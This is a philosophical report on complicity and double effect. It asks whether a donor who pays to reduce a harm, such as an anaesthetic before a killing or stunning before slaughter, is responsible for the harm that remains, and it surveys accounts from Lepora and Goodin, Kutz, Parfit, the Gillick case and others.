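# Complicity and double effect: is a donor who pays to reduce a harm responsible for the harm that remains?

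## The question and a basic case

In moral philosophy, complicity is involvement in another person's wrongdoing that can make one answerable for it. The lookout at a burglary is complicit in the burglary. It is harder to say whether someone is complicit when they pay to make a harmful act less bad and somebody else performs it, for instance by funding electrical stunning before slaughter or an anaesthetic before an execution. The payer means well and the victim suffers less, but the act still happens, and the payer has helped fund the events around it. The payer might appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm one may not intend may sometimes be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a good act. Whether the payer needs that doctrine depends on what they are accused of.

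### The basic case

A man is going to kill a victim slowly and painfully. A bystander cannot stop him, but she can pay for an anaesthetic, which a third person will give the victim before the killing begins. She pays, and the victim feels nothing and dies at the hour the killer had already chosen.

In this report, the bystander is called the donor and the killer is called the principal. A principal may also be an institution, such as a prison or a slaughterhouse. The anaesthetic is a harm-reducing intervention, which is a measure that makes a harmful act less bad for those it affects without stopping the act. The accompanying harm is the harm that the principal still does once the measure is in place, in this case the victim's death.

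The case is deliberately simple. The donor cannot rescue anyone, the principal does not need the anaesthetic, and nobody takes the payment as a sign that the killing is acceptable. Real cases fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and many disagreements about real donors are about which condition fails.

People who think the donor should pay tend to find this obvious. The blog post *a very simple case for giving to shrimp* argues that anyone who would spend a penny to anaesthetise 150 lobsters before a cook boils them has the same reason to fund the stunning of farmed shrimp. A companion post, *rebutting every objection to giving to the shrimp welfare*, imagines that a dollar could spare nearly 4,000 people the agony of slow suffocation, though not death. In both cases the donor aims to reduce suffering and does so, and neither argument requires her to approve of the killing.

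Critics reply that she has now taken part. *Killing Them Softly*, an essay against humane slaughter, calls better killing methods a way of "enabling the whole evil enterprise to keep going". Abolitionist Approach's *Animal Welfare Regulation, “Happy Exploitation,” and Speciesism* points out that nobody campaigns for "humane" slavery or "humane" child abuse, and infers that campaigners for humane slaughter must be applying a lower moral standard to animals. The comparison has some force against a public campaign, but much less against the donor in the basic case. Someone who could slip a painkiller to a slave before a flogging would not be endorsing slavery by doing so, and it would be strange to tell her not to.

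*The Dilemma of Humane Execution and Humane Slaughter* (2014), a column on the legal commentary site Verdict, is by a more divided critic who opposes both practices. The column argues that complaining about how someone dies tacitly implies that some other way of killing the same victim might be fine. But it also grants that inflicting suffering is "an independent offense" against a victim whose life the killer takes unjustly. So the basic case involves two harms, the death and the pain, and the donor removes the pain.

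According to the column, palliative care is plainly good because nobody can save a terminal patient, whereas making executions and slaughter less painful is suspect because a society could end them altogether. That is a fair complaint against a legislature, but it applies poorly to a donor, who can no more end the killing alone than a nurse can cure a terminal patient.

### Three questions

Arguments about donors often run like this: she paid for part of the killing, so she is complicit in it, so she should not have paid. Each "so" skips a step. There are at least three separate questions here:

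1. Contribution: did the donor play a causal part in bringing about the principal's act or its result?
2. Wrongness: was it wrong to pay?
3. Answerability: for what, if anything, can others properly hold the donor to account?

The answers can differ in almost any combination. According to some moral theories, a person can contribute to a killing without acting wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of a driver who takes terrorists to the place where they will kill a policeman, because his own family will die if he refuses. The driver contributes to the killing, but some philosophers hold that he may drive them there, though he may not shoot the policeman himself for the same reason.

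Paying can also be wrong when the donor contributes nothing to the harm. Suppose she buys the anaesthetic with money she owed for her own child's medicine. That may well be wrong, but for reasons unrelated to the killing.

In *An ethical defense of safer supply*, Krieger (2026) argues that if a client of a supervised injection site, where people inject drugs under medical watch, overdoses with equipment the site supplied, the staff bear some moral responsibility for that outcome. Whether they are also culpable depends on whether they took part in anything wrong. On this view, a person can be answerable for a result, meaning that they owe an explanation for it, and still have a good explanation.

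The donor might be responsible for the victim's lack of pain, which would call for thanks. She might also be responsible for the victim's death, or for later killings that her payment made easier. The question "Is she complicit?" doesn't distinguish between these, so someone who answers yes because of the later killings can seem to be accusing her of this victim's death.

### Harm, wrong, responsibility and blame

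A harm makes someone worse off. A wrong is a breach of what one person owes another, or of what morality requires. A storm can harm people without wronging them, and so can a shopkeeper who takes a rival's customers by selling better bread. A broken promise may wrong someone without making them worse off. In the basic case, the principal's killing is by stipulation both a harm and a wrong, so the donor cannot deny complicity by arguing that there was no wrongdoing. Krieger makes that argument for doctors who prescribe heroin to patients with severe addiction, on the grounds that the medical drug use they support is not immoral.

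"Responsible" has several senses, and people confuse them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* separates causal responsibility, as when a faulty gasket is responsible for a breakdown, from the kind we mean when we hold a captain responsible for a shipwreck. Many things helped to sink the ship, but we single out the captain as the one who may have to feel remorse, take the blame or make amends. In a third sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets aside, a responsibility is a duty, as when someone says that a rich country has a responsibility to help a poor one. When we ask whether a donor is responsible for the harm that remains, we are asking about accountability, the kind of responsibility the captain has. Causal responsibility matters as evidence for it. A donor may also have a duty to go on opposing a killing without being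 to blame for it.

Aristotle excused people for what they did under force of circumstance, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from this the principle that we are not responsible for what we cannot control. This favours the donor, who does not control the principal. But she does control her own payment, so the principle protects her only if the payment can be distinguished from the killing, and her critics deny that it can.

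Some philosophers identify blame with a judgement about the person blamed, others with resentment or indignation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets out the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a change in how one relates to someone whose conduct has damaged the relationship. For Scanlon, blame responds to the meaning of an act, which is separate from whether the act was permissible. Suppose two donors pay the same sum for the same anaesthetic. One cannot bear the thought of the victim's pain. The other owns shares in the company that does the killing and wants its customers to feel less troubled by it. If the payment is permissible for one of them, it may well be permissible for both, but the victim's family would still have good reason to think differently of the shareholder.

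A person accused of wrongdoing has two standard replies. They can offer a justification, claiming that the act was not wrong because the moral reasons supported it, or an excuse, admitting that the act was wrong but denying that they deserve blame. Donors almost always offer a justification. The donor in the basic case knew what she was paying for, nobody threatened her, and she would do it again.

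Suppose the vial was mislabelled and held a paralysing drug, so that the victim stayed awake but could not cry out, and the donor had no means of finding out. On the traditional view, paying was wrong but her ignorance excuses her. *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing* (Bruno 2022) challenges that view with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is lethal, and she cannot tell which is which. Suppose C is the cure. If what she ought to do depended only on the facts, she ought to prescribe C. But a conscientious doctor would prescribe A, and prescribing C would be reckless even though it would cure the patient. What one ought to do therefore seems to depend on what one has reason to believe. If that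 is right, the donor did nothing wrong and needs no excuse.

Bruno extends the argument to threats and compulsions, but ignorance matters most for donors, who rarely know everything their money will do. If a payment turns out years later to have kept a bad practice going, a philosopher who thinks the facts alone settle what is right will call the payment wrong and then ask whether the donor has an excuse. Someone persuaded by Jill's case will ask what the donor could reasonably have expected when she paid.

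### Judging by outcomes and judging by acts

Consequentialists assess a choice by the states of affairs it brings about. The basic case is nearly trivial for them, because a future in which the victim dies without pain is better than one in which the victim dies in pain. It makes no difference whose money was involved, because a good outcome gives everyone the same reason to produce it. Some consequentialists count violations of rights as bad in themselves, alongside suffering, but that changes nothing here because there is one killing either way. A consequentialist who objects to the payment has to find some other effect, such as a better use for the money or more killings later on. Verdict, a column that argues in this style, backs legal challenges to painful executions but rejects campaigns for humane animal products, largely because it expects that the challenges might hasten abolition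 and the campaigns might increase demand.

Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. In the versions most relevant here, each of us has a special duty not to do wrong ourselves, even when doing so would reduce wrongdoing overall. Most of the theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys still do not condemn the donor, though this duty may seem to support the critic. Some forbid intending evil, and the donor intends a painless state, not a death. Others forbid causing evil, but they count a death as a killing only if an agent's own willed act causes it. Someone who merely enables or aids another agent to cause the death falls outside the strict prohibition.

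Acts of aiding that fall outside it are still not always permitted. They can be justified if enough good comes of them, which implies that they need some justification. A critic can therefore charge the donor with complicity without showing that she killed anyone. The critic has to show that she gave the killer a kind of help that needs a defence, and that relieving pain is not a sufficient defence.

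### Harm reduction in the narrow and the wide sense

The donor's payment reduces harm, but "harm reduction" is also the name of a public health movement that began in the mid-1980s in response to HIV, when drug users and their allies pressed for clean needles instead of punishment. Floris (2025), in *What Is the Point of Harm Reduction?*, defines it as a social and public health approach behind policies whose main goal is to lessen the health and social harms of risky, stigmatised behaviour, "without necessarily attempting to extinguish the causing behaviours". The term therefore doesn't cover everything that reduces harm. King (2020) observes in *Harm Reduction* that seat belts and speed limits reduce harm too, but hardly anyone calls them harm reduction programmes. People reserve the term for measures aimed at behaviour that is illegal or frowned upon, or at people whom society treats badly.

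Floris has good reason to keep the term narrow, since a definition that included every guard rail would be of little use to a movement for drug users and sex workers. But the narrow definition would leave out most of the donors discussed here, because slaughter is legal and in most places respectable, and its main danger falls on the animal. Other philosophers use the term more broadly. Kleinig (2008), in *The Ethics of Harm Reduction*, places drug programmes within a larger family of harm-minimising practices, and Turner (2025), in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, treats the public health tradition as one part of a general philosophy of harm reduction that also covers food and transport. Turner's own principle is about replacing harmful practices, whereas the donor leaves the practice in place. The broad sense suits the donor's question because complicity depends on her relation to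 the principal's act, not on the stigma attached to it.

The wide sense includes cases that differ importantly in who makes the harmful choice. A clinic that hands out clean needles protects the person who chooses to inject, while a charity that pays for stunning before slaughter protects an animal from what someone else chooses to do.

Arguments that work for the clinic may therefore fail for the charity. Floris compares harm reduction to throwing a rope to someone who is determined to cross a damaged bridge. Throwing the rope shows concern for the walker's safety and respect for the walker's ability to make sensible choices. If a guard is marching a prisoner across, throwing the rope still shows concern for the prisoner, but it no longer shows respect for a choice, because the prisoner made none. The throw is easier to defend in one respect, since it helps the person who suffers the wrong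 and not the one who commits it. But the rope may also make it easier for the guard to get the prisoner across, a worry that didn't arise with the lone walker.

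## What makes a person complicit in another's wrong

Whether someone who throws the prisoner a rope is complicit in what the guard does depends on what complicity requires, which philosophers dispute. A getaway driver never enters the bank but plainly shares in the robbery. An account of complicity should therefore count him as complicit without also counting everyone who ever sold him petrol.

### Knowing contribution

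After Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, gave a medical talk in a poor country at war, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when he raped people. She said yes. According to *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review in Ethics & International Affairs, this exchange prompted the book that she and the philosopher Robert Goodin published in 2013. Her position was much like the donor's, because her advice might spare a victim infection or pregnancy but would not prevent the rape. She wondered whether giving it had made her complicit.

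She and Goodin set the threshold for complicity low. Anyone who knowingly and voluntarily contributes to another person's wrongdoing is complicit, whatever her purpose. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, break this into three conditions. The contribution must be voluntary and not accidental. The contributor must know that her act contributes, or be culpably ignorant of it. She must also know that what she contributes to is wrong, or be culpably ignorant of that.

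To be complicit in a wrong, a person must contribute to it causally, but a potential causal contribution is enough. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, illustrates this with a back-up sniper. The first sniper hits the target, so the back-up isn't needed. But the first might have missed, and the killing would then have depended on the back-up, so he counts as a contributor too.

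Looser ties to a wrongdoer count as complicity only if they causally contribute to the wrong. Lepora and Goodin list connivance (tacit assent), condoning (which they use narrowly, for forgiving a wrong), consorting (keeping the wrongdoer's company) and contiguity (being physically close). If a gang commits a second burglary because it knows that a neighbour never reports anything, the neighbour's connivance has become complicity.

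Co-principals, at the other extreme, commit acts that are part of the wrong itself. Everyone in a gang of bank robbers is a co-principal, including the lookout and the getaway driver, because each has adopted the plan and carries out a share of it. On this view, the lookout has done something worse than complicity, though most people would call the lookout complicit.

Complicity also comes in degrees. Lepora and Goodin measure them with four factors:

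- Badness: how bad the principal's wrong is.
- Responsibility: how voluntary the contribution was, and how much the contributor knew about its role and about the wrong.
- Contribution: how central it was to the wrong, how close it came in the chain of causes, whether anyone could reverse it, when it happened, and how far the contributor made or followed the wrongdoer's plan.
- Shared purpose: how far the contributor's aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly she holds them and how much they guide what she does.

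The summary gives their formula for combining the factors:

blame for complicity = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has a responsibility score of zero, so his blame is also zero. He is complicit but blameless according to the summary, but not complicit at all under Stanbury and colleagues' version of the conditions. The formula adds shared purpose instead of multiplying by it, so a person who detests the crime can still deserve blame for helping.

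To compare the donor with a getaway driver, we need a driver who is not a member of the gang. Suppose the robbers hire him for a flat fee, and he knows what they are doing but did not help plan it. The scores below are only illustrative and run from 0 to 1. For comparison, we give the donor a 1 for responsibility.

| Factor | Hired getaway driver | Donor in the basic case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1: he chose the job and knew what it was | 1: she chose to pay and knew about the killing |
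| Badness of the wrong | 0.5: armed robbery | 1: killing |
| Centrality | High: the robbers need to get away | None: the killer does not need the anaesthetic |
| Proximity | Close: he waits outside the bank | Close in time, but not a step towards the death |
| Reversibility | He can drive off until the robbers get in | Nobody can take the drug back once the victim has had it |
| Contribution overall | 0.6 | 0 |
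| Shared purpose | 0.3: he wants them to escape | 0 |
| Blame for complicity | (1 × 0.5 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.3) = 0.6 | (1 × 1 × 0) + (1 × 0) = 0 |

The donor doesn't share the killer's purpose, so her blame is zero only because her contribution is zero. Suppose the anaesthetic also stops the victim from struggling, so that the killer finishes sooner and runs less risk of injury. If that raises her contribution to 0.1, her blame also rises to 0.1. She is much less to blame than the driver, but she is now complicit, even though the killing horrifies her. A potential contribution would also make her complicit. If there was a realistic chance that the victim's screams would make the killer lose his nerve, the anaesthetic removed that chance. The basic case stipulates that there was no such chance, but in many real cases there may be one.

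Oddly, the formula does not scale shared purpose by the badness of the wrong, so sharing a shoplifter's aims adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's. It also gives a positive score to someone who shares the wrongdoer's purpose but does nothing to help, although Lepora and Goodin deny that such a person is complicit. The formula therefore makes sense only once we have established that the person contributed to the wrong.

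Its treatment of badness is more useful. The badness factor measures the wrong, not the wrongdoer's guilt. The reading notes *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)* give the book's example of Sam, who threatens to kill Jim's wife to make Jim shoot a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acts under duress. So if a donor has contributed to an execution, the fact that the executioner was only following orders doesn't lower her score.

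Many people will object that the threshold is too low. The book discusses a postman in Nazi Germany whose deliveries included death sentences. If he knew what was in the letters, or should have known, he seems to meet all three conditions. Lepora and Goodin can reply that complicity on their view is only *pro tanto* blameworthy, meaning blameworthy before anyone has weighed the reasons on the other side. A complicit person needs a justification, but may have one. Oskar Schindler contributed to the German war effort, but he had a very good justification because he was protecting Jews from the Holocaust. According to the review, Lepora and Goodin want people to notice their complicity early, before they have gone too far to change course.

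That is sensible advice for an aid agency, but most people hear "complicit" as a condemnation. A critic who proves only that a donor meets this threshold has not justified that condemnation. The donor in the basic case doesn't meet it, because she helps spare the victim pain and does not contribute to the killing.

### Enabling, facilitating and condoning

In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema (2016) also holds that an accomplice must perform a contributing act, but he adds that performing one is always blameworthy. He distinguishes enabling a harm, facilitating it and condoning it. A contributor enables a harm if it could not have happened without her contribution. If it could have, she at most facilitates it, which means making it easier or more likely. To condone a harm is to treat it as acceptable.

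A review of the book *Complicity and Moral Accountability* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates enabling and facilitating with an assassination. Someone who sells the assassin a rifle enables the killing, and someone who advises him on the best place to shoot from facilitates it. If the next dealer along the street would have sold him a similar rifle, whether the sale was necessary depends on which fact matters, that the rifle he fired came from this dealer or that he would have had a rifle anyway.

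Condoning fits awkwardly with the other two, because people can condone a wrong after it is over. Mellema allows that someone who covers for a wrongdoer afterwards may be complicit in the original wrong. The reviewer objects that nobody can contribute to something already finished. The person who covers for a thief contributes to a second wrong, the thief's evasion of justice. That seems right, so a critic who calls a donor complicit for condoning killing should be able to name a killing that happened after she did so.

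Mellema also treats "morally blameless complicity" as a contradiction in terms and largely leaves justifications aside. The reviewer complains that this neglects some classic puzzles, such as the undercover police officer who helps a gang in order to catch it. The officer wants to know before acting whether helping would be right, and it is not much use to tell him that all helping is blameworthy. Donors ask the same question, so Lepora and Goodin's version, on which complicity creates a case to answer, is more useful to them.

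On Mellema's account, the donor in the basic case is not an accomplice. The killer could kill without the anaesthetic, so she does not enable him. The anaesthetic makes the killing neither easier nor more likely, so she does not facilitate it. Nor does she treat the killing as acceptable. But if the anaesthetic kept the victim still, Mellema would judge her more harshly than Lepora and Goodin would. He would count her as a facilitator and therefore blameworthy, even though she paid only to prevent agony.

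### Taking part without making a difference

Some people seem complicit in a wrong even though their own acts made no difference to whether it happened. When Allied bombers attacked Dresden in 1945, the firestorm would have happened even if any one pilot had dropped no bombs. If complicity required making a difference, none of the pilots would be complicit in the firestorm.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz, who discusses the bombing of Dresden in *Complicity* (2000), denies that complicity requires a causal contribution. In his view, each pilot is complicit because he has a participatory intention, meaning that he intends to do his part in something the group does together. He is complicit even if he thinks of himself as merely flying a plane. Donohue (2021), in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity*, describes how Kutz's idea applies to a company that makes chemical weapons. An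 employee who dislikes the weapons and cares only about the salary is still accountable to the victims if he took the job voluntarily and could easily have found out what the company produces.

This account correctly counts the getaway driver as complicit, because he does his part in the robbery on purpose, even if the robbers could have escaped without him.

Donohue objects that the account cannot correctly identify who is complicit when the wrong is not the group's aim. Suppose sexual harassment is common in an office. Harassment is not the company's purpose, so employees do not take part in it by doing their jobs, and on Kutz's view the colleagues who laughed at the jokes are not complicit. If we widen the view to cover everything that goes on at the company, all the employees become complicit, including any who reported the harassment. Neither result is right. Some employees are complicit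 because of what they failed to do, which an account based on participation does not cover. This is a good reason to deny that Kutz has described all complicity, but it gives less support to a critic of the donor, because that critic accuses her of something she did.

In the basic case, the donor and the third person act together to relieve the victim's pain. She takes no part in the killing. The killer's plan has no role for her, and she would be delighted if it failed. On Kutz's account, she is not complicit, and would not become so merely because the anaesthetic made the killing easier as a side effect.

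This conclusion is less certain if the anaesthetic is a step in the killer's procedure. A technician who injects it on a prison's schedule, as a member of the execution team, seems to be a participant even if he cares only about the prisoner's pain. He resembles the weapons company's reluctant employee, who intentionally does his part without sharing the company's aim. Someone who pays for that step is at least closer to being a participant than the donor in the basic case.

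### Authorising someone else to act

Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, doubts that most cases need a special theory of complicity. Suppose a man wants an innocent enemy dead. In one version he asks a friend to do the killing, and reckons there is a 60 per cent chance the friend will agree. In another he builds a killing machine that works 60 per cent of the time. The enemy dies in both. Bazargan-Forward argues that the man is liable on the same basis each time, because he culpably caused a death, and that it makes no difference that one death depended on another person's choice.

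Following H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, the legal theorist Sanford Kadish held that nobody can, strictly speaking, cause another person's free act. He concluded that the law needs a separate doctrine to hold accomplices liable. Bazargan-Forward replies that this view treats free acts as uncaused events, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that our choices depend on our brains.

Cases remain in which the helper made no difference. A villain asks a city's criminals for money to hire an assassin. They send hundreds of small gifts, far more than he needs, and he hires the assassin. A particular contributor's money may go unspent, yet she seems liable for the murder.

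Bazargan-Forward explains this by arguing that she made the villain her agent. He promised to hire an assassin if he received enough money, and she accepted the promise by giving money on that understanding. A person who authorises someone to pursue a goal on her behalf can be liable for what that agent foreseeably does to achieve it, even if she did not cause him to do it.

In his other, much milder example, a disabled woman asks a friend to tidy her front yard. The friend happens to drive past the house without knowing whose it is, dislikes the mess, tidies it and recklessly damages the neighbours' orchids. The request did not cause any of this, but Bazargan-Forward thinks the woman is liable for the damage. Many people would probably hold only the friend liable.

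The main objection is that accepting a promise is too weak a basis for making someone an agent, given how much liability follows. Bazargan-Forward answers that agency comes in degrees. It is stronger when both sides see themselves as having that relationship, when the agreement is firm and when more is at stake. The agency between the villain and his contributors is weaker because their arrangement is informal, but stronger because a life depends on it. He leaves open how to weigh these factors against each other, so we can conclude from his account that the contributors are liable, but not how liable they are.

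This account is the most relevant to donations because it depends on whom the donor authorised and to do what. One test, drawn from the assassination fund, is to ask what would give a contributor grounds for complaint. If the villain spent the money on a holiday, his contributors would have a complaint against him. In the basic case, the donor would have no complaint if the killer changed his mind and released the victim, but she would have one if the third person pocketed her money and never gave the anaesthetic.

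So the third person is her agent, and she may be answerable if that person carelessly gives too small a dose and the victim wakes up. She is not answerable for the killing, because the killer is not her agent and she did not culpably cause it.

### Silence and acting as though

Agatha tells her roommate Brianna in detail how she plans to cheat on an exam. Brianna hopes she won't, but nods along and says nothing. Agatha cheats, and would have cheated whatever Brianna said. Donohue thinks Brianna is complicit, although she neither took part nor made a difference.

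According to Donohue, we have duties concerning other people's decisions. These include speaking sincerely, taking reasonable care to be accurate, and taking care that our conduct does not create or confirm someone's false beliefs. A person who fails in such a duty regarding a particular wrong is complicit in that wrong if the other person goes on to commit it. For example, if you tell Albert that there is nothing wrong with breaking promises, you are complicit if he then breaks a promise to Cindy, but not if he steals from her instead.

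Donohue offers this as only one way of becoming complicit. The getaway driver seems to be a counterexample to any wider claim, since he could tell the robbers that theft is wrong and still be complicit in the robbery. Donohue answers that conduct also expresses a moral stance. By driving, the driver acts as though the robbery is permissible, and that breaches his duty whatever he says.

Even if we accept these duties and hold Brianna responsible for her silence, it is not obvious why she should also answer for the cheating. Donohue draws on Kant's claim that someone who lies to a murderer about where his intended victim is can be held responsible for the death if the lie happens to lead the murderer to the victim. Kant thought we are responsible for bad consequences that follow from breaching a duty, but not for those that follow from doing our duty. Donohue limits this principle to wrongs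 that match the duty breached, which makes it somewhat less strange. But many philosophers find Kant's verdict on the liar incredible, so it is weak support for holding Brianna responsible for the cheating.

The basic case does not specify whether the donor has said anything to the killer. If he explained his plan and she nodded along, Donohue's account may well make her complicit. This holds even though she could not have changed his mind, since Brianna could not have changed Agatha's. But the fault would then lie in her silence, so a bystander who nodded along and kept her money would be equally complicit. Fear of the killer might excuse either of them, and neither would have to repeat an objection she had already made.

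Paying would make the donor complicit only if it amounted to acting as though the killing were permissible. The Verdict column made a similar charge when it argued that objecting to one method of killing tacitly accepts another. But driving robbers to a bank is hard to explain except as support for the robbery, whereas someone who thought the killing monstrous might well buy an anaesthetic. On this account, the payment does not make the donor complicit, though her silence might. If it does, she can avoid complicity by telling the killer that what he is doing is wrong.

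### Whether accomplice law requires purpose

Criminal courts have faced the same disagreement about purpose in deciding when a helper is guilty. The UK Supreme Court set out the basic rules for England and Wales in *R v Jogee* (2016). A person who assists or encourages a crime, for example by funding a bank robbery, is an accessory and is guilty of the same offence as the principal, who carries it out. The prosecution does not have to prove that the help affected the outcome, although help can be too remote from the crime to count. The accessory must intend to assist and must know the facts that make the principal's act a crime, but need not want the crime to happen. The court suggested that an arms supplier might be guilty without wanting any particular offence to follow.

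"Intend to assist" is ambiguous. The article *Can I help you?* (2018) gives the example of a brewer who sells beer to someone he knows will resell it without a licence. The brewer is guilty if intending to assist only requires knowing that the sale will help, but innocent if it requires selling in order to help and he only wants to be paid. Bazargan-Forward describes the same split in American law. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand required an accomplice to act with the purpose of making the crime succeed. Other lawyers think that knowledge is enough, and others would let the requirement vary with the crime.

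The case closest to the donor's is about contraception. In 1980 the British health department advised doctors that they could, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without telling the parents. Victoria Gillick asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful. Most of the argument was about parents' rights and a girl's capacity to consent, but her lawyers also argued that such a doctor would be aiding and abetting unlawful sex. When a man has sex with a girl under 16, only he commits a crime, because the law exists to protect her. So the doctor, like the donor, gives something to the person who needs protection while knowing that somebody else will probably commit the offence.

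In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985), three of the five judges in the House of Lords rejected the argument that a doctor who prescribes contraception to a girl under 16 is complicit in unlawful sex. Lord Fraser said that guilt would depend on the doctor's intentions, and that a doctor who honestly acted in the girl's best interests was unlikely to commit an offence. Lord Scarman accepted that a doctor who prescribed in order to make the sex easier might well be guilty, but he called honest clinical judgement "a complete negation of the guilty mind". Lord Bridge said that the criminal law exists to protect girls from the consequences of sex, above all pregnancy. Where the law is unlikely to protect a girl, he reasoned, a doctor who gives her the only effective protection does not act against public policy.

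Lord Brandon dissented. He argued that two things deter a couple from the offence, the criminal law and the fear of pregnancy, and that contraception largely removes the second. He concluded that prescribing contraception necessarily promotes, encourages or facilitates the offence, whoever prescribes it and for whatever reason. He also rejected the reply that some girls would have sex anyway.

Lord Brandon was probably right that contraception makes the offence easier in some cases. The majority did not need to deny this, because they thought the doctor's reasons mattered more. Their wording is a little strained. A doctor can know that a prescription will make sex more likely, and if knowledge is enough for intention, she intends to assist, however good her medical reasons. It would be clearer to say that she is justified, since otherwise it is hard to see why the arms supplier may be guilty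 and the doctor is not.

*Gillick* helps donors but does not settle their case. The donor shares the doctor's aim of protecting the person whom the offence threatens, but she does not hold the doctor's position, and Lord Scarman relied partly on the medical profession's power to punish doctors who abuse that position. In the basic case she would not need the precedent, because she has not assisted or encouraged the killing. If the anaesthetic made the killing easier, she would need it, but Lord Brandon's argument would then count against her, particularly if the victim's pain had been holding the killer back.

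None of these accounts implies that the payment is wrong in the basic case. Their conclusions diverge once the anaesthetic makes the killing slightly easier, because they differ on whether contributing to a wrong is enough to make someone complicit and whether a good purpose prevents that.

| Account | Must she contribute to the killing? | Does her purpose matter? | Basic case | If the anaesthetic also makes the killing easier |
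|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lepora and Goodin | Yes, actually or potentially | Only to the degree of blame | Not complicit | Complicit to a small degree, with a case to answer |
| Mellema | Yes | Not to whether she enables or facilitates | Not complicit | Complicit and blameworthy |
| Kutz | No | Yes: she must intend to take part | Not complicit | Not complicit, unless she takes part in the killer's procedure |
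| Bazargan-Forward | Not if she authorised the killing | Yes: it fixes what she authorised | Not complicit | Not through authorisation; directly liable only if she culpably caused harm |
| Donohue | No | No: what matters is her duty regarding the killer's decision | Not complicit by paying; perhaps by silence | The same |
| English law after *Gillick* | She must assist or encourage, but need not make a difference | Yes for doctors; disputed for others | Not an accessory | Uncertain |

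## Which harm the donor's money contributes to

Whether the donor contributes to the killing depends on what her money causes. It might help cause the victim's death, change how the victim dies, or only prevent the pain. A critic and a defender may describe the same payment differently, as paying for a killing or paying for an anaesthetic.

### The counterfactual test

One way to find out what an act causes is to compare what happens if someone does it with what would have happened otherwise. Parfit (1984) defines harm and benefit this way in *Reasons and Persons*. An act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had the agent acted differently, and benefits them if it leaves them better off. This holds even when other people's acts are also among the causes.

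In the basic case, the victim dies at the hour the killer chose, and the donor's payment changes only how painful the death is. By this test, the payment benefits the victim and harms nobody. The donor causes the victim to die painlessly rather than painfully, but she does not cause the victim to die rather than live. The critic can truthfully add that this painless death would not have happened without her, but this only restates the benefit, because the alternative was a painful death at the same hour.

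Some people instead give each contributor a share of the total result. Parfit tests this view with a rescue. Flood water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that saves them. Four are already going. You could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If each of the five rescuers gets credit for a fifth of the hundred, joining counts as saving twenty lives, which is better than saving ten. But the four can save the miners without you, and the other ten will die if you join. In a second version, only four people are available, including you, so all the miners die unless you join. This time you could save fifty people elsewhere. A quarter share of the hundred is only twenty-five lives, so on the share view you should save the fifty, and fifty fewer people survive overall.

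Critics of donors sometimes assign a donor a share of the harm equal to her share of the spending. Suppose stunning makes up 2 per cent of what a slaughterhouse spends on killing 1,000 animals, and a donor pays for it. This method would assign her twenty deaths. If the slaughterhouse would have killed all 1,000 animals anyway, the right number is zero. But the method can also assign her too few. If the slaughterhouse would have closed without her money, her donation keeps all 1,000 killings going, and she cannot claim to be responsible for only twenty.

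### Harms with more than one sufficient cause

The counterfactual test has a well-known difficulty. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. He would still have died if only one of them had fired, so by the test neither harmed him, though both plainly acted wrongly.

Parfit keeps the test and adds that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The relevant group is the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. X and Y form such a group. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that does not implicate Fred Astaire, because X and Y could have prevented the death without him.

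Two of Parfit's other cases resemble the donor's more closely, because they involve a painless death that forestalls a painful one. In the first, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that kills painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. In the second, Y kills the poisoned man painlessly as a side effect of saving someone else's life, and does so only because the man is about to die in pain anyway. Parfit condemns Y in the first case, because the man would have lived only if both X and Y had acted differently. He approves of Y in the second, because Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him, so X alone harmed him.

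The donor's case is easier than either version of Y's, since she does not kill anyone. The victim would have lived if the killer had acted differently, so the killer is a group of one. If he has an accomplice ready to kill the victim if he doesn't, the group has two members. Neither group includes the donor, because its members could have spared the victim without her acting differently.

The claim about groups works less well when there are many small donors. Suppose five people each send a gift towards a machine that four gifts would have paid for. No single donor made a difference, but any of the ten possible pairs of donors could have prevented the purchase by keeping their money, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit acknowledges that cases like this need a further principle.

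### "It would have happened anyway"

People often defend a morally doubtful act by saying that someone else would have done it. The best-known discussion of this replacement argument is Bernard Williams's, in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). In his example, George, a chemist with small children and no job, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that works on them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone keener, who will probably advance the research faster.

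Williams thinks a utilitarian must find it obvious that George should accept. He argues that this reasoning leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". George objects to doing the research himself, and the fact that a keen rival would otherwise do it doesn't answer that objection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* quotes a harsher example from the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Hans's availability does not reduce Franz's guilt.

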